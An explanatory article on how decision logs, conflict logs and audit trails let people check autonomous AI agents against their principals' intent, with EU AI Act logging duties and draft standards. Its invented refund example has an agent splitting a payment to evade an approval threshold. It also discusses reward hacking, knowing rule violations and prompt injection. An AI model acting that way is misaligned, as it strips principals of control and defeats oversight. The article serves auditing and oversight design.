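# Decision logs for autonomous AI agents: what records of decisions and conflicts reveal about departures from a principal's intent

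## What a decision log records and what it is compared with

A decision log is a record of the choices made during a piece of work, with the authority and reasons for each. Committees and engineering teams have long kept such logs. When an AI system works on its own, a log also allows a person who was not watching to check whether the system did what they wanted.

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, with little human involvement between the steps. It is built around a language model. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the surrounding software as supporting planning, memory and the use of outside tools such as search engines, databases and payment systems. An agent asked to arrange a holiday would compare destinations, plan an itinerary and book the flights.

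The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from common law and economics, which Kolt brings together. In common law, agency is a relationship in which one party agrees to act for another and under the other's control. Economists use the term more loosely, for almost any case in which somebody delegates work and cannot fully observe it. The looser sense suits software, which cannot agree to anything in the legal sense. In both senses, the principal is exposed because the agent has information that the principal lacks. The law addresses this in part by requiring the agent to keep the principal informed and to "keep and render accounts", and an AI agent's records serve the same purpose as those accounts.

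Intent is what the principal wants, including purposes and limits not stated in the written instructions. A departure is conduct that goes against that intent, whether by mistake, misreading or deliberate choice.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. The owner of an online shop has a backlog of complaints. She tells a group of agents to clear it by Friday and to seek her approval for any refund above $200. One agent takes up the complaint of a customer to whom the shop owes $340. It issues a refund of $170 and, a few minutes later, another refund of $170. The payment software stores two rows:

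| Time | Agent | Customer | Action | Amount | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14:02 | refunds-2 | C-118 | refund | $170 | not required |
| Wed 14:09 | refunds-2 | C-118 | refund | $170 | not required |

The decision in each row follows the owner's rule, but together the decisions defeat its purpose because one customer received $340 over one complaint and the owner never had the chance to say no.

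### Five kinds of record

The two rows come from an event log, where the software around the agent records the agent's actions. The log's main merit is that the agent plays no part in producing it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, insists that anyone making a checkable claim about an agent must name the writer of each record, since trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

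Event logs still leave out a good deal. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned, so a reviewer cannot reconstruct what happened. In another of the paper's cases, an agent sends an email, but the log omits that the agent first tried to send a different one, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved the reworded version. A reviewer then cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. A draft at the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, lists further gaps in current agent logs, including the lack of any link between an agent's identity and its actions. Zhao points out that no field in any log reveals an event that nobody recorded. Neither row of the shop's log contains the $340 that the shop owed.

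A reviewer would look for that figure in the transcript, the full sequence of messages, recorded reasoning, tool calls and results in one run. The AI company Anthropic also calls this a "trace" or "trajectory". The model writes part of the text, and the surrounding software stores it along with the tools' results. In the shop's transcript, the reviewer might find the customer's letter, the sum, and some lines on how the agent arrived at two payments. Those lines may be missing, because some systems do not keep the model's reasoning. If a coordinating agent had told the refund agent to avoid anything that needs a sign-off, that message might survive only in the coordinator's transcript, since each transcript covers only one run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the task of keeping such records coherent to whoever operates the orchestration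 layer, the software that coordinates several agents.

A decision record is narrower and more deliberate than a log of an agent's actions. It is a structured entry stating what somebody decided, on what authority, for what reason and with what alternatives. The trade publication TechTarget distinguishes audit trails from decision trails. An audit trail records what happened, when, through whom and with what approval. A decision trail also records the evidence available, what the AI recommended, what the human reviewer saw and which policy applied. A log can establish that an agent completed a step without establishing whether it should have.

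*Brain API* (2026), which describes control software for agents, attributes much of the difference to whether the log records alternatives. A checker that receives one proposed action and admits or rejects it has no information about the options that were passed over, so its log cannot contain them. Real designs vary in how much they record. Entries in GitLab's *Decision log*, a planned feature for software projects, intended for both people and agents to read, have a description, a status (pending or decided), an author, a date and sometimes an assignee. There are no separate fields for reasons or alternatives, which would have to go into the description.

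The agent, the software that made the selection, or a person who gave approval may write a decision record. When the agent writes it, the stated reason is only the agent's own account. The larger weakness is that a decision record exists only if a person or software treated the moment as a decision. If the refund agent split a payment as a routine step, it left no record of choosing to do so.

A conflict log collects the entries in which an agent or its software notes that instructions, rules, goals or agents conflicted, and how the conflict was settled. *Think Before You Act* (2026) offers a possible format for an entry: the agent, the action it intends, the rules it retrieved, its reasoning on whether they permit the action, and the resulting decision, such as to proceed or to escalate to a person. In the shop, an entry could record that the Friday deadline favours speed while the approval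 rule makes the agent wait for the owner. She would find that entry more useful than a hundred rows of payments. But the log will not include a conflict that neither the agent nor its software noticed. Armesto and Kolb (2026) make a related point in *Toward a Science of Intent*. Signals such as denied permissions and conflicting citations help to estimate where a task is underspecified, but they are not the underspecification itself.

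The last of these is the self-report, the agent's own account of what it did, usually its final message. The agent alone determines what goes into it. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. How often such messages are accurate is an empirical question. A self-report can also be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the refund agent closes with "Complaint resolved. No refund above $200 went out without approval." Both sentences are true under the rule as the payment software applies it, and the owner would have no reason to look further.

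### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

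They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Auditability does not guarantee accountability, however, because good records have no effect if nobody examines them. A full verdict in their scheme has five parts: the action, the context in which it occurred, whether the action complied, who or what was responsible, and how well the record resists alteration. Any of these can fail while the others hold. Responsibility is often hard to establish, because it may run from a user through an agent, an add-on skill and a tool to an outside service, while the log records only the last of these.

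All of this measures conduct against a *stated* policy. Nian and colleagues consider only rules that software can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval, and they call a rule undecidable when the record lacks a field needed to check it. That restriction is sensible for an auditor, but it is narrower than what the shop owner wants to know. If her approval rule is checked against each payment separately, the log has every field needed, and the verdict is "comply" both times. An auditor could properly audit her system and she would still not learn that anything had gone wrong.

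### What the reviewer has to bring

An agent departs from its principal's intent when what it does differs from what the principal wanted. A log of the agent's actions shows, at best, what the agent did, so the reviewer has to establish what the principal wanted. Zhao sets a similar precondition for any audit. Before reaching a verdict, the parties must settle the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records and who wrote them, and the rule for deciding.

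Suppose the customer had made two separate complaints, each about a $170 item. The payment software would have stored the same two rows, and the owner would have been content. The rows alone therefore can't show whether the agent departed from the owner's intent. A reader would also need to know whether the payments settled one debt or two, which the software did not store, and why the owner had a threshold.

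She never wrote that reason down, and principals seldom do. Kolt observes that an agent's instructions and authority are often, if not always, open to interpretation. Spelling out every contingency takes time that delegating was meant to save. Principals sometimes leave matters open on purpose because they expect the agent to be better placed to decide when the question arises. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) connects the difficulty of giving complete instructions to research that long predates AI agents, including the economic theory of incomplete contracts and John McCarthy's "qualification problem", the difficulty of listing every condition an action depends on.

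Shared habits fill in much of what a human employee's instructions leave out. An AI agent does not automatically know an organisation's standards of conduct, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), and may interpret a task in a way no employee would. The gap between instruction and intent also widens over time. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that an agent on a standing instruction stores the instruction without its purpose, and keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on.

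Armesto and Kolb have a formal way of writing the particular gap in the shop's rule. They call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking its *delegation envelope*. For a sequence of actions the envelope is

$$D^{*}=\{(a_1,\dots,a_k) : a_j \in D_j \text{ for every } j, \text{ and } G(a_1,\dots,a_k)\}$$

where *D*ⱼ is the envelope for step *j* taken alone and *G* is a condition on the sequence as a whole, such as a limit on cumulative risk. In their example an institution lets a person draft a payment instruction, and lets the same person approve a payment, but forbids anyone to do both in one workflow. In the shop each refund lies inside its own envelope, because 170 is less than 200. The missing *G* would be something like "refunds on one complaint add up to no more than $200 unless the owner approves". A reviewer who adds that condition on Saturday is judging the agent by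 a sentence that nobody gave it.

Agency law gives some support for holding an agent to a purpose that its instructions don't state. The American *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, on which Kolt relies, requires an agent to "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". The duty of loyalty also forbids an agent to exploit gaps in its instructions for its own benefit or a third party's without the principal's consent. But a reviewer who knows the outcome can read almost any purpose into an instruction, and the refund agent, unlike a dishonest clerk, kept no money for itself. The defensible test is what a reasonable reader could have inferred on Wednesday afternoon. Such a reader could see without hindsight that a threshold protects nothing if anyone can avoid it by paying in two parts, but other unstated purposes will be much harder to defend.

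### Four kinds of departure

Once a reviewer has established a departure, its kind matters, because each calls for a different repair.

In a technical error, something fails between the plan and the result. For example, everyone understands that the shop owes a customer $170, but the payment call times out, the software repeats it, and the customer receives the money twice.

An agent misreads an instruction when it acts on a meaning the principal did not intend. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of complaints might close every complaint without answering it. Armesto and Kolb describe this as solving a plausible but unauthorised problem. Even ordinary phrases can be misread this way. "Notify the customer" can mean drafting a message, sending it, or asking for approval to send it.

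In another case, the agent follows the wording of an instruction but defeats its purpose, as with the two refunds. It can do this without a bad motive. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* makes this point about reward hacking, in which an agent does well on its assigned objective by exploiting an omission in its requirements or in the model of the world used to check its work. Reward hacking, the paper notes, requires neither deception nor an intent to evade evaluation. An agent looking for the fastest permitted way to settle a complaint before Friday can end up making two payments without ever considering why the owner set a limit.

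In a knowing violation, the agent recognizes that a rule, or the reason behind it, bears on the action and acts against it anyway. Kolt calls it an open scientific question how to uncover what an AI agent knows, so a working definition has to rely on the text the agent leaves. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) has a coding scheme for the text of agents that recommend a non-certified vendor despite a rule against it. The agent may not mention the rule, may mention it without treating it as a constraint, may name it and then override it ("technically we should", followed by a "but"), or may cite its own instructions to obey regulations and still recommend the vendor. The last two are reasonable evidence of a knowing violation. Failing to mention the rule is not, though it does not rule one out.

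The refund rows would look the same under all four causes. If the payment tool has a ceiling per transaction and split one $340 request in two, the cause was technical. If the agent took the threshold for an instruction to keep every payment small, it misread the owner. If its reasoning contains a line such as "one payment would need approval, so split it", the violation was knowing, even though the agent followed the letter of the rule. The cause may also lie outside the agent, since the customer's complaint could have contained hidden text instructing any agent that read it to pay in two parts, which is known as prompt injection. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on securing agents that call tools, warns that without decision traces such manipulation is hard to distinguish afterwards from an agent's own harmful mistake. A reviewer who has only the payment rows, the size of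 the debt and the owner's reason for the threshold can go no further than the finding "obeyed against its purpose", which makes no claim about why the agent split the payment.

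## Turning a principal's intent into questions a log can answer

The shop owner's log lacked the information she needed because nobody had asked, before the agents started, what she might later want to learn from it. To avoid this, someone needs to list what the principal wants, turn as much of the list as possible into rules that software can check, work out which fields each rule needs, and write down what remains for a person to judge. This should happen before the first run, because nobody can later add data that the software did not store.

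### From wishes to rules

A principal's list usually mixes tasks, such as "Answer every complaint by Friday," with qualities the work should have throughout, such as "Keep me in control of large payouts." Requirements engineers call these qualities softgoals. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) puts tasks and softgoals on one diagram and looks for tasks that affect both a goal and a softgoal. In the shop, issuing a refund helps clear the backlog but weakens the owner's control over her money, so refunds need a detailed record. Looking up a delivery date affects only the backlog, so a brief entry is enough.

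Written instructions are the obvious first source of questions. To examine how far such instructions can be checked, *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) split the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 required, forbade or set conditions on an action. A language model did most of the labelling, and people reviewed a sample of 100. Of the 1,361 rules, 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style. Another 38% required checking the contents of files, 29% matched a single event such as a command, and 16% required checking several events together ("run tests before committing").

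Software can observe what 83% of the rules concern, but only 26.4% of those observable rules spelled out every command and path that a check would need. Most of the rest used phrases like "the full test suite", which somebody has to resolve for the particular project. Only about 22% of all the rules can therefore be checked as written. Rules that span several events, like the owner's missing rule about split refunds, were the hardest to check, with 95% depending on context. Coding instructions deal largely with commands and files, so a shop's or a hospital's instructions would probably be even harder to check. The study also counts only the wishes that somebody wrote down.

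An agent's owner has to decide what a vague wish means before it can become a rule. *interwhen* (2026) gives "respond as soon as possible" as a fuzzy rule and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as an informal guideline. The owner can make the first checkable by setting a time limit, such as 24 hours. That limit is a new decision, though, and an agent that takes 23 hours to answer a customer whose wedding is tomorrow has met it without doing what the owner wanted.

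Language models can draft the formal rules. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use a model to translate plain instructions into Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. They then check that each requirement in the text has at least one formal rule (coverage) and that each formal rule has support in the text (faithfulness). Enforcing the rules for a simulated airline's customer service raised the agents' average task success from 74.7% to 81.5%, so translation can work well enough to be useful.

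One of the airline rules blocks a booking with luggage unless the customer asked for luggage. This comes close to checking what the customer wanted. It works because the software extracts the customer's preference from the conversation and stores it as a fact, so the verdict is wrong if the extraction is wrong.

Both checks are limited to the policy's text. Palumbo and colleagues write that if a policy leaves out a condition, enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent". *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) adds that ambiguous wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules, and that a compact rule language may be unable to express limits over time, such as a weekly cap on refunds. A person still has to compare the rules with what the principal wants.

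### From rules to fields

Zhao proves that if two histories leave the same records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, no sound method can decide the claim from those records. A designer can therefore test a log by imagining, for each rule, one history in which the agent follows it and one in which the agent breaks it, then looking for a field that would tell the two apart. In the shop, a complaint number would distinguish one complaint paid in two halves from two separate complaints.

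Approvals need the same treatment, because a yes-or-no column doesn't show what the person approved. Zhao takes a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email" and rewrites it so that it can be checked. The new version covers one month's outgoing emails with attachments. Each must fall within a permission that a signed-in person granted beforehand and that names the recipient and the attachment's digital fingerprint. Without the fingerprint, an agent could get approval for one file and send another. Anyone who relies on the verdict needs to know that the rewritten claim is narrower than the original, since it drops emails without attachments and lets a person approve a whole batch at once. In the shop, an approval entry would need the complaint number and the total that the owner agreed to.

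Starting from what is easy to log gives worse results. Yu describes a reusable "Action Audit Trail" that should hold each tool call with its parameters, the request that triggered it, the agent's reasoning and a timestamp. The accompanying code sample stores only the time, session, function name and phase of the call. It is a sketch, but a programmer who copied it for the shop would have a log without amounts, so they couldn't use it to check any refund rule.

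### Five dimensions of an auditable record

Deriving fields rule by rule can leave gaps between the rules. Nian and colleagues offer a more general checklist, built on their five-part verdict:

$$V=(s,\,c,\,\nu,\,r,\,\sigma), \qquad \nu\in\{\text{comply},\ \text{violate}\}$$

Here *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* the finding under a stated policy, *r* the chain of responsibility and *σ* the record's protection against alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the record, called a dimension, and each dimension has two measures.

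| Dimension | Part of verdict | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | *s* | Action Coverage Rate: share of relevant actions that left any entry. Record Fidelity: average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | *c* | Lifecycle Phase Coverage: share of phases, such as attempts, blocks, approvals and retries, visible in the record. Gap Burden: total length of the phases that are not visible |
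| Policy checkability | *ν* | Structural Policy Decidability Rate: share of rules that the record can decide. Audit Detection Latency: time from a violation to the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | *r* | Attribution Completeness: share of relevant actions traceable all the way to the principal. Attribution Chain Depth: average number of links recovered |
| Evidence integrity | *σ* | Integrity Strength: a scale from no protection to digital signatures. Verification Cost: time needed to check the protection |

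The two measures in each pair detect different faults. The shop's log includes both refunds, so the coverage rate is 100%. If a reviewer needs the amount, the customer and the complaint to reconstruct what a refund did, fidelity is 67%, because the log holds two of those three fields. Suppose the owner gave the task to a coordinating agent, which passed it to the refund agent. Because the log identifies only the refund agent, chain depth is one link out of three and attribution completeness is zero.

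A run counts as auditable in this scheme when seven of the ten measures meet thresholds that the organisation sets. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, are left out because they describe how good or how laborious an audit is, not whether one is possible. The paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds. Nobody can calculate the coverage rate from the log alone, because it is a share of everything relevant that happened, including actions that left no entry.

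### Why one missing field is enough

A rule checked against a record has three possible outcomes: comply, violate, or undecidable, written ⊥. Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents* gives a condition for the last. Let *π* be a rule and *F*<sub>π</sub> the set of fields it requires. Let *S*<sub>π</sub> be the steps of the run whose entries could help to decide it, including, for example, the step in which the owner gave approval. Let *F̂*(*s*; *L*) be the fields about step *s* that a reviewer can recover from the record *L*. Provided that *S*<sub>π</sub> is not empty,

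$$\exists f\in F_\pi \ \text{ such that } \ f\notin \widehat{F}(s_i;\mathcal{L}) \ \text{ for all } s_i\in S_\pi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(\mathcal{L})=\bot$$

If checking a rule requires a field that no relevant entry contains, the log can't show whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are. A shop that logs a million refunds without complaint numbers can't add up the refunds on a single complaint. It also can't check any other rule that groups, compares or orders refunds by complaint.

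Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", and the proof follows almost directly from their definition of a required field. Taken literally, the result is also too strict. Suppose each customer may receive at most $200 in refunds per week, and a week's log, known to be complete, holds one refund of $50 with no customer number. The limit was kept, whoever the customer was, even though a field is missing. Having every field doesn't guarantee an answer either. If the complaint number appears only in the entry for the customer's letter, the amount appears only in the entry for the payment, and nothing links the two entries, the log still can't show whether the rule was followed.

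An older method handles partial information more precisely. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) mark each condition in a rule as true, false or unknown, simplify the rule, and keep what remains as a "residual policy" to check when more information arrives. A recorded approval satisfies the rule "within $200 or approved", so the missing customer number no longer matters.

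Many rule engines treat every fact as either true or false, with no value for "unknown", so they can give wrong results on old logs with missing records. FORGE, the enforcement tool that Palumbo and colleagues built, treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If a rule blocks sensitive calls that lack approval, a missing approval record blocks the call. This is a sensible default before the call is made, because the agent can ask again. Applied to last month's log, the same rule would report a violation even if the call had been approved and the record was later lost. Missing data can also cause the opposite error. Under a rule that blocks emails containing secrets, a missing "secret" label lets the email through.

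In Zhao's case, no record of permission survives for one email, because the permission server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. He classes the email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate finding. An auditor could not infer a violation from the missing record, because the agent may have had permission.

### The refund rules under two record designs

Suppose the owner, with some help, arrives at five rules. A narrow log stores the time, agent, action, amount and approval of each payment. A wide log adds the customer number and the complaint number. Applied to the two $170 refunds on one $340 complaint, they give these results:

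| Rule | Fields needed | Narrow log | Wide log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The owner approves any single refund above $200 | amount, approval | comply | comply |
| B. Refunds to one customer in a week total at most $200 unless the owner approves | amount, approval, time, customer | undecidable | violate |
| C. Refunds on one complaint total at most $200 unless the owner approves | amount, approval, complaint | undecidable | violate |
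| D. Refunds on one complaint never exceed what the shop owed on it | amount, complaint, sum owed | undecidable | undecidable |
| E. No agent closes a complaint without answering it | complaint, closure, reply | undecidable | undecidable |

The share of decidable rules is

$$\text{SPDR}=\frac{|\{\pi_j\in\Pi:\pi_j(\mathcal{L})\neq\bot\}|}{|\Pi|}$$

where Π is the set of rules. It comes to 1/5, or 20%, for the narrow log and 3/5, or 60%, for the wide one.

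The shop's actual log falls between the two because it records a customer number but no complaint number. That is enough to check rules A and B, and it would have alerted the owner to the split refund. It would also have raised a false alarm about a customer with two separate $170 complaints, since B is based only on the customer. Rule C is much closer to what she meant, and adding a column for the complaint number would make it possible to check.

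Rule D needs the sum owed, which is in the customer's letter. If the refund agent reads the letter and fills in that field, any misreading will enter the record that is supposed to reveal it. The same problem arises if the agent enters complaint numbers, so the complaints software should assign them.

The owner set the threshold because she wanted a say before a large sum left the business, and no log field captures that intent. Rule C is a good guess at it, but an agent could comply with A, B and C and again leave her without a say by giving the customer $340 in store credit, which is not a refund. She could add a rule about store credit, and then one about free replacements, but each new rule would cover only a case that somebody had thought of.

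### What a "comply" verdict leaves open

The decidability rate is useful for comparing two record designs under the same rules, but it is easy to manipulate when used as a target. Every rule counts the same, so adding five trivial ones ("every refund has an amount") raises the narrow log's rate from 20% to 60% without storing anything new. Deleting rules B to E instead raises it to 100%, which is also the rate assigned by convention when there are no rules.

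A badly written rule is just as easy to satisfy as a well-written one. Rule A gives "comply" under both designs, although the owner never had a chance to give her view. A reviewer testing for a departure from intent should therefore check the rules when the log shows a run of "comply" verdicts, particularly where the agent came close to a limit many times.

Each verdict also concerns only one action. Zhao treats a claim about all of an agent's actions as supported only if there is evidence that the record missed none of them, but one proven exception is enough to contradict the claim.

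No one yet knows how much the five dimensions help in practice. *Auditable Agents* is a position paper, and its evidence comes from its authors' own tools. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, which are at best indirect evidence about record-keeping. Their firewall checks and records each tool call with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A model's response takes seconds, so delay is a weak reason for a builder not to store a verdict beside each action. But they have not carried out a full audit of a deployed system with known violations, so we don't know whether high scores go with correct verdicts. Zhao's email case was constructed for teaching, so it isn't evidence from a deployed system either.

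The larger restriction is that the scheme covers only rules about structure. "The agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" falls outside it, because checking it requires understanding the text and knowing what else the recipient knows. In some real laws, a large share of the conditions are of this kind. Garg and colleagues formalised the 84 clauses of the American health privacy rule that govern the sending of patient data. They estimated that software could settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. In the remaining 43, just over half, people would have to decide more than a fifth of the conditions. For example, one clause lets a hospital give information to the police if it believes that a death was suspicious, and a program cannot check what the hospital believes.

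The residual policy is a good model for the last of the four steps. After the software has settled what it can, a person receives a short list of specific open questions, which is much easier to work with than an instruction to "review the log". For the shop, the questions might be whether the agent's reply really answered the complaint and whether the owner would have wanted to see this payment first. The list should name who answers each question, because otherwise a report that shows only the decidable rules will look complete.

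### Declaring a purpose before acting

A log can record what an agent said it was about to do, and why, as well as what it did. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) proposes a ledger that records each proposed action, the decision on it and the policy in force. An auditor can then recheck every decision from the ledger and the policies, without access to the running system. With an ordinary log, the auditor has to reconstruct events from timestamps and the state of the system.

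If the payment software had required a stated purpose before releasing any refund, the refund agent might have entered "settles complaint 57 in full" at 14:02. The 14:09 payment on the same complaint would contradict that entry, and the reviewer could see this without any theory about the agent's reasoning. Or the agent might have entered "first half of $340 owed on complaint 57". The reviewer would then know that the agent had recorded the full debt before any money moved. Such entries are useful because the agent writes them before it pays. An agent that explains a payment after the owner has complained can fit the explanation to the outcome.

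If the record is intact, a declaration proves only that the agent produced certain words before it acted, not that the stated purpose was why it acted. Garg and colleagues faced the same limit with messages between hospitals, each of which carries a machine-readable purpose. A program can read the label "surgery", but they leave it to a person to decide whether that purpose counts as treatment under the rule, and they acknowledge that senders may tag a message's contents inaccurately. The limit also applies to human declarations. In Zhao's email case, the chat interface logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but that doesn't establish what the employee understood or intended.

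The "intent" in *Intent-Driven Computing* is a declared action, which is much narrower than what a principal wants. Free text also makes filler easy, since an agent can write "customer refund" every time. Filler is harder to write when the agent must answer set questions about which complaint the refund is for, how much the shop owes in total, and whether further payments will follow. If the agent answers "no" to the last question at 14:02 and pays again at 14:09, software can find the contradiction, although the agent may only have changed its plan.

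## Choosing a logging standard and meeting legal duties

The shop owner worked out the fields for her log from her own rules. Other organisations have less freedom, because a law may require them to keep logs or an auditor may expect a particular format. The European Union's AI Act requires logging for some systems. Standards bodies and individual engineers are also writing formats for AI logs, but most are still drafts.

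### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events ..." throughout their lifetime. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

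A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for purposes that aren't personal. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both.

The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider must work out which events and fields serve the three purposes.

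Article 12 doesn't mention reasons, rejected alternatives or the instructions that a system received. It requires traceability appropriate to the system's "intended purpose". The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* ties that purpose to the use intended by the provider, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, which may differ from what the principal wants. For example, an employer might tell a recruiting agent to favour people who can start in March, but never to reject anyone on that ground alone. The provider's documentation wouldn't contain that instruction, so a log could satisfy Article 12 and still lack the fields needed to show whether the agent followed it.

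Article 19 sets the retention period for providers and Article 26(6) sets it for deployers, as quoted in a non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisor for AI. Providers and deployers must both keep the automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, most likely data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions that must already document their internal governance under EU law keep the logs as part of that documentation.

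Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control. A firm that rents an agent from a vendor may control few of the agent's logs, so it should secure access to the rest in the contract before an incident occurs.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation postponed them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The logging duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, a delay of 12 months.

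### Agents outside the high-risk category

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what people use it for, not on how autonomous it is. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. AESIA's three worked examples are systems for job promotion, insulin delivery and biometric recognition for work attendance.

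Many common agents are therefore not high-risk. An agent that handles refunds, writes software, books travel or summarises documents is not high-risk merely because it acts autonomously. The same agent would normally become high-risk if its owner used it to rank job applicants. Article 6 also exempts some systems in the Annex III areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but not systems that profile people.

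So Article 12 doesn't require the shop owner to log anything. Data protection law still applies to any customer details she logs. Otherwise, she can choose a format based on whether it has room for the fields her rules need.

### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

Two official standards on AI logging are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation. The European one refers to it, fits it into EU law and adds an "Annex Z", which maps the standard's requirements to provisions of the AI Act. Once the EU has formally cited the finished European standard, a provider that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities presume the provider meets the duties listed in the annex.

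StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes ISO/IEC 24970 as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use together with a risk management system. An information model sets out what kinds of data a log contains and how they relate. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the model in Annex A of the draft is a sample to adapt, and the standard imposes no fixed schema. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and produce logs that no single program can read.

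VDE's outline lists three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The information to log includes error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks, escalations and recovery steps, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. This list works well for technical errors, such as a payment that times out and goes through twice, but less well for a departure that looks like success. The two $170 refunds produced no errors, retries or escalations, so most of these fields would have been empty.

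The European draft is closer to the legal text. It covers risk management to identify which events to log, logging for post-market monitoring, events that deployers need, content for the instructions for use, and special provisions for remote biometric identification. According to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a firm that only uses somebody else's agent is not its main audience.

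Neither standard was finished when Smith wrote on 5 June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft, and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment on a draft. The enquiry text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dates from May. ISO/IEC 24970 doesn't seem to have been published since. StandICT.eu lists it as a final draft, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry, still classes it as a project, although already under the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026". Publication may be close, so a builder should check ISO's catalogue before describing a product as compliant with either standard.

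### Three individual drafts at the IETF

The formats with the most detailed fields for agents come from drafts that individuals have submitted to the IETF. These drafts have no standing as standards. Anyone can submit one, it expires after six months unless its author renews it, and it carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". The first version of *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) lists the standards track as its intended status, but the IETF's status page for the draft shows no intended status and no responsible group.

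The current version of Agent Audit Trail requires twelve fields in every record. They identify the record, the agent, its version and the session, and give the time, the type of action, its details and its outcome. Others show how strongly the agent's identity has been verified and whether the entry was written before, during or after the action. The last two link the record to the previous one, which makes later changes detectable.

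An entry about a decision must include the type of decision. It may also include a policy citation, a confidence score, the number of alternatives considered and a hash of the agent's reasoning. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. It can confirm that a stored copy of the text is unchanged, but nobody can recover the text from it. A reviewer could learn that the refund agent considered two alternatives without learning what they were.

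Sharif chose hashes to protect privacy. The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and puts them in separate storage with its own access controls. This is reasonable if the raw data is kept as long as the log. If the shop deletes its transcripts after a month, the hashes of the agent's reasoning will be useless to anyone investigating after that. Disk space is little reason to delete early, since Sharif estimates that 10,000 records a day take up between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes a year. The draft recommends keeping the records of high-risk systems for twelve months, twice the legal minimum, to leave time for audits and investigations.

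The coordinator's record names the agent that received a delegated task, but the receiving agent's records have no field for the agent that assigned it. A reviewer who starts from a suspicious refund therefore has to search the coordinator's records for a reference to the refund agent.

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a way to record an agent's reasons in words. Before each action, the agent submits a declaration to an enforcement component, which logs it before checking whether policy allows the action. The declaration states the requested action, the goal, the agent's confidence, whether a person should decide, and the basis for the request, such as a rule, an instruction, the agent's own inference or a retry after a refusal. An agent that retries must also state what has changed since the last attempt.

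After the action, the enforcement component runs a check called "commitment verification". The check is much narrower than its name suggests, because it compares only the name of the declared action with the name of the one that took place. If the refund agent declared and issued a refund at 14:02, then did the same at 14:09, both would match. The goal field is more promising, because an agent may reuse a goal's identifier for several actions that serve that goal. Software could then group the two refunds under "settle complaint 57". However, the agent assigns the identifier and could just as easily use a new one each time.

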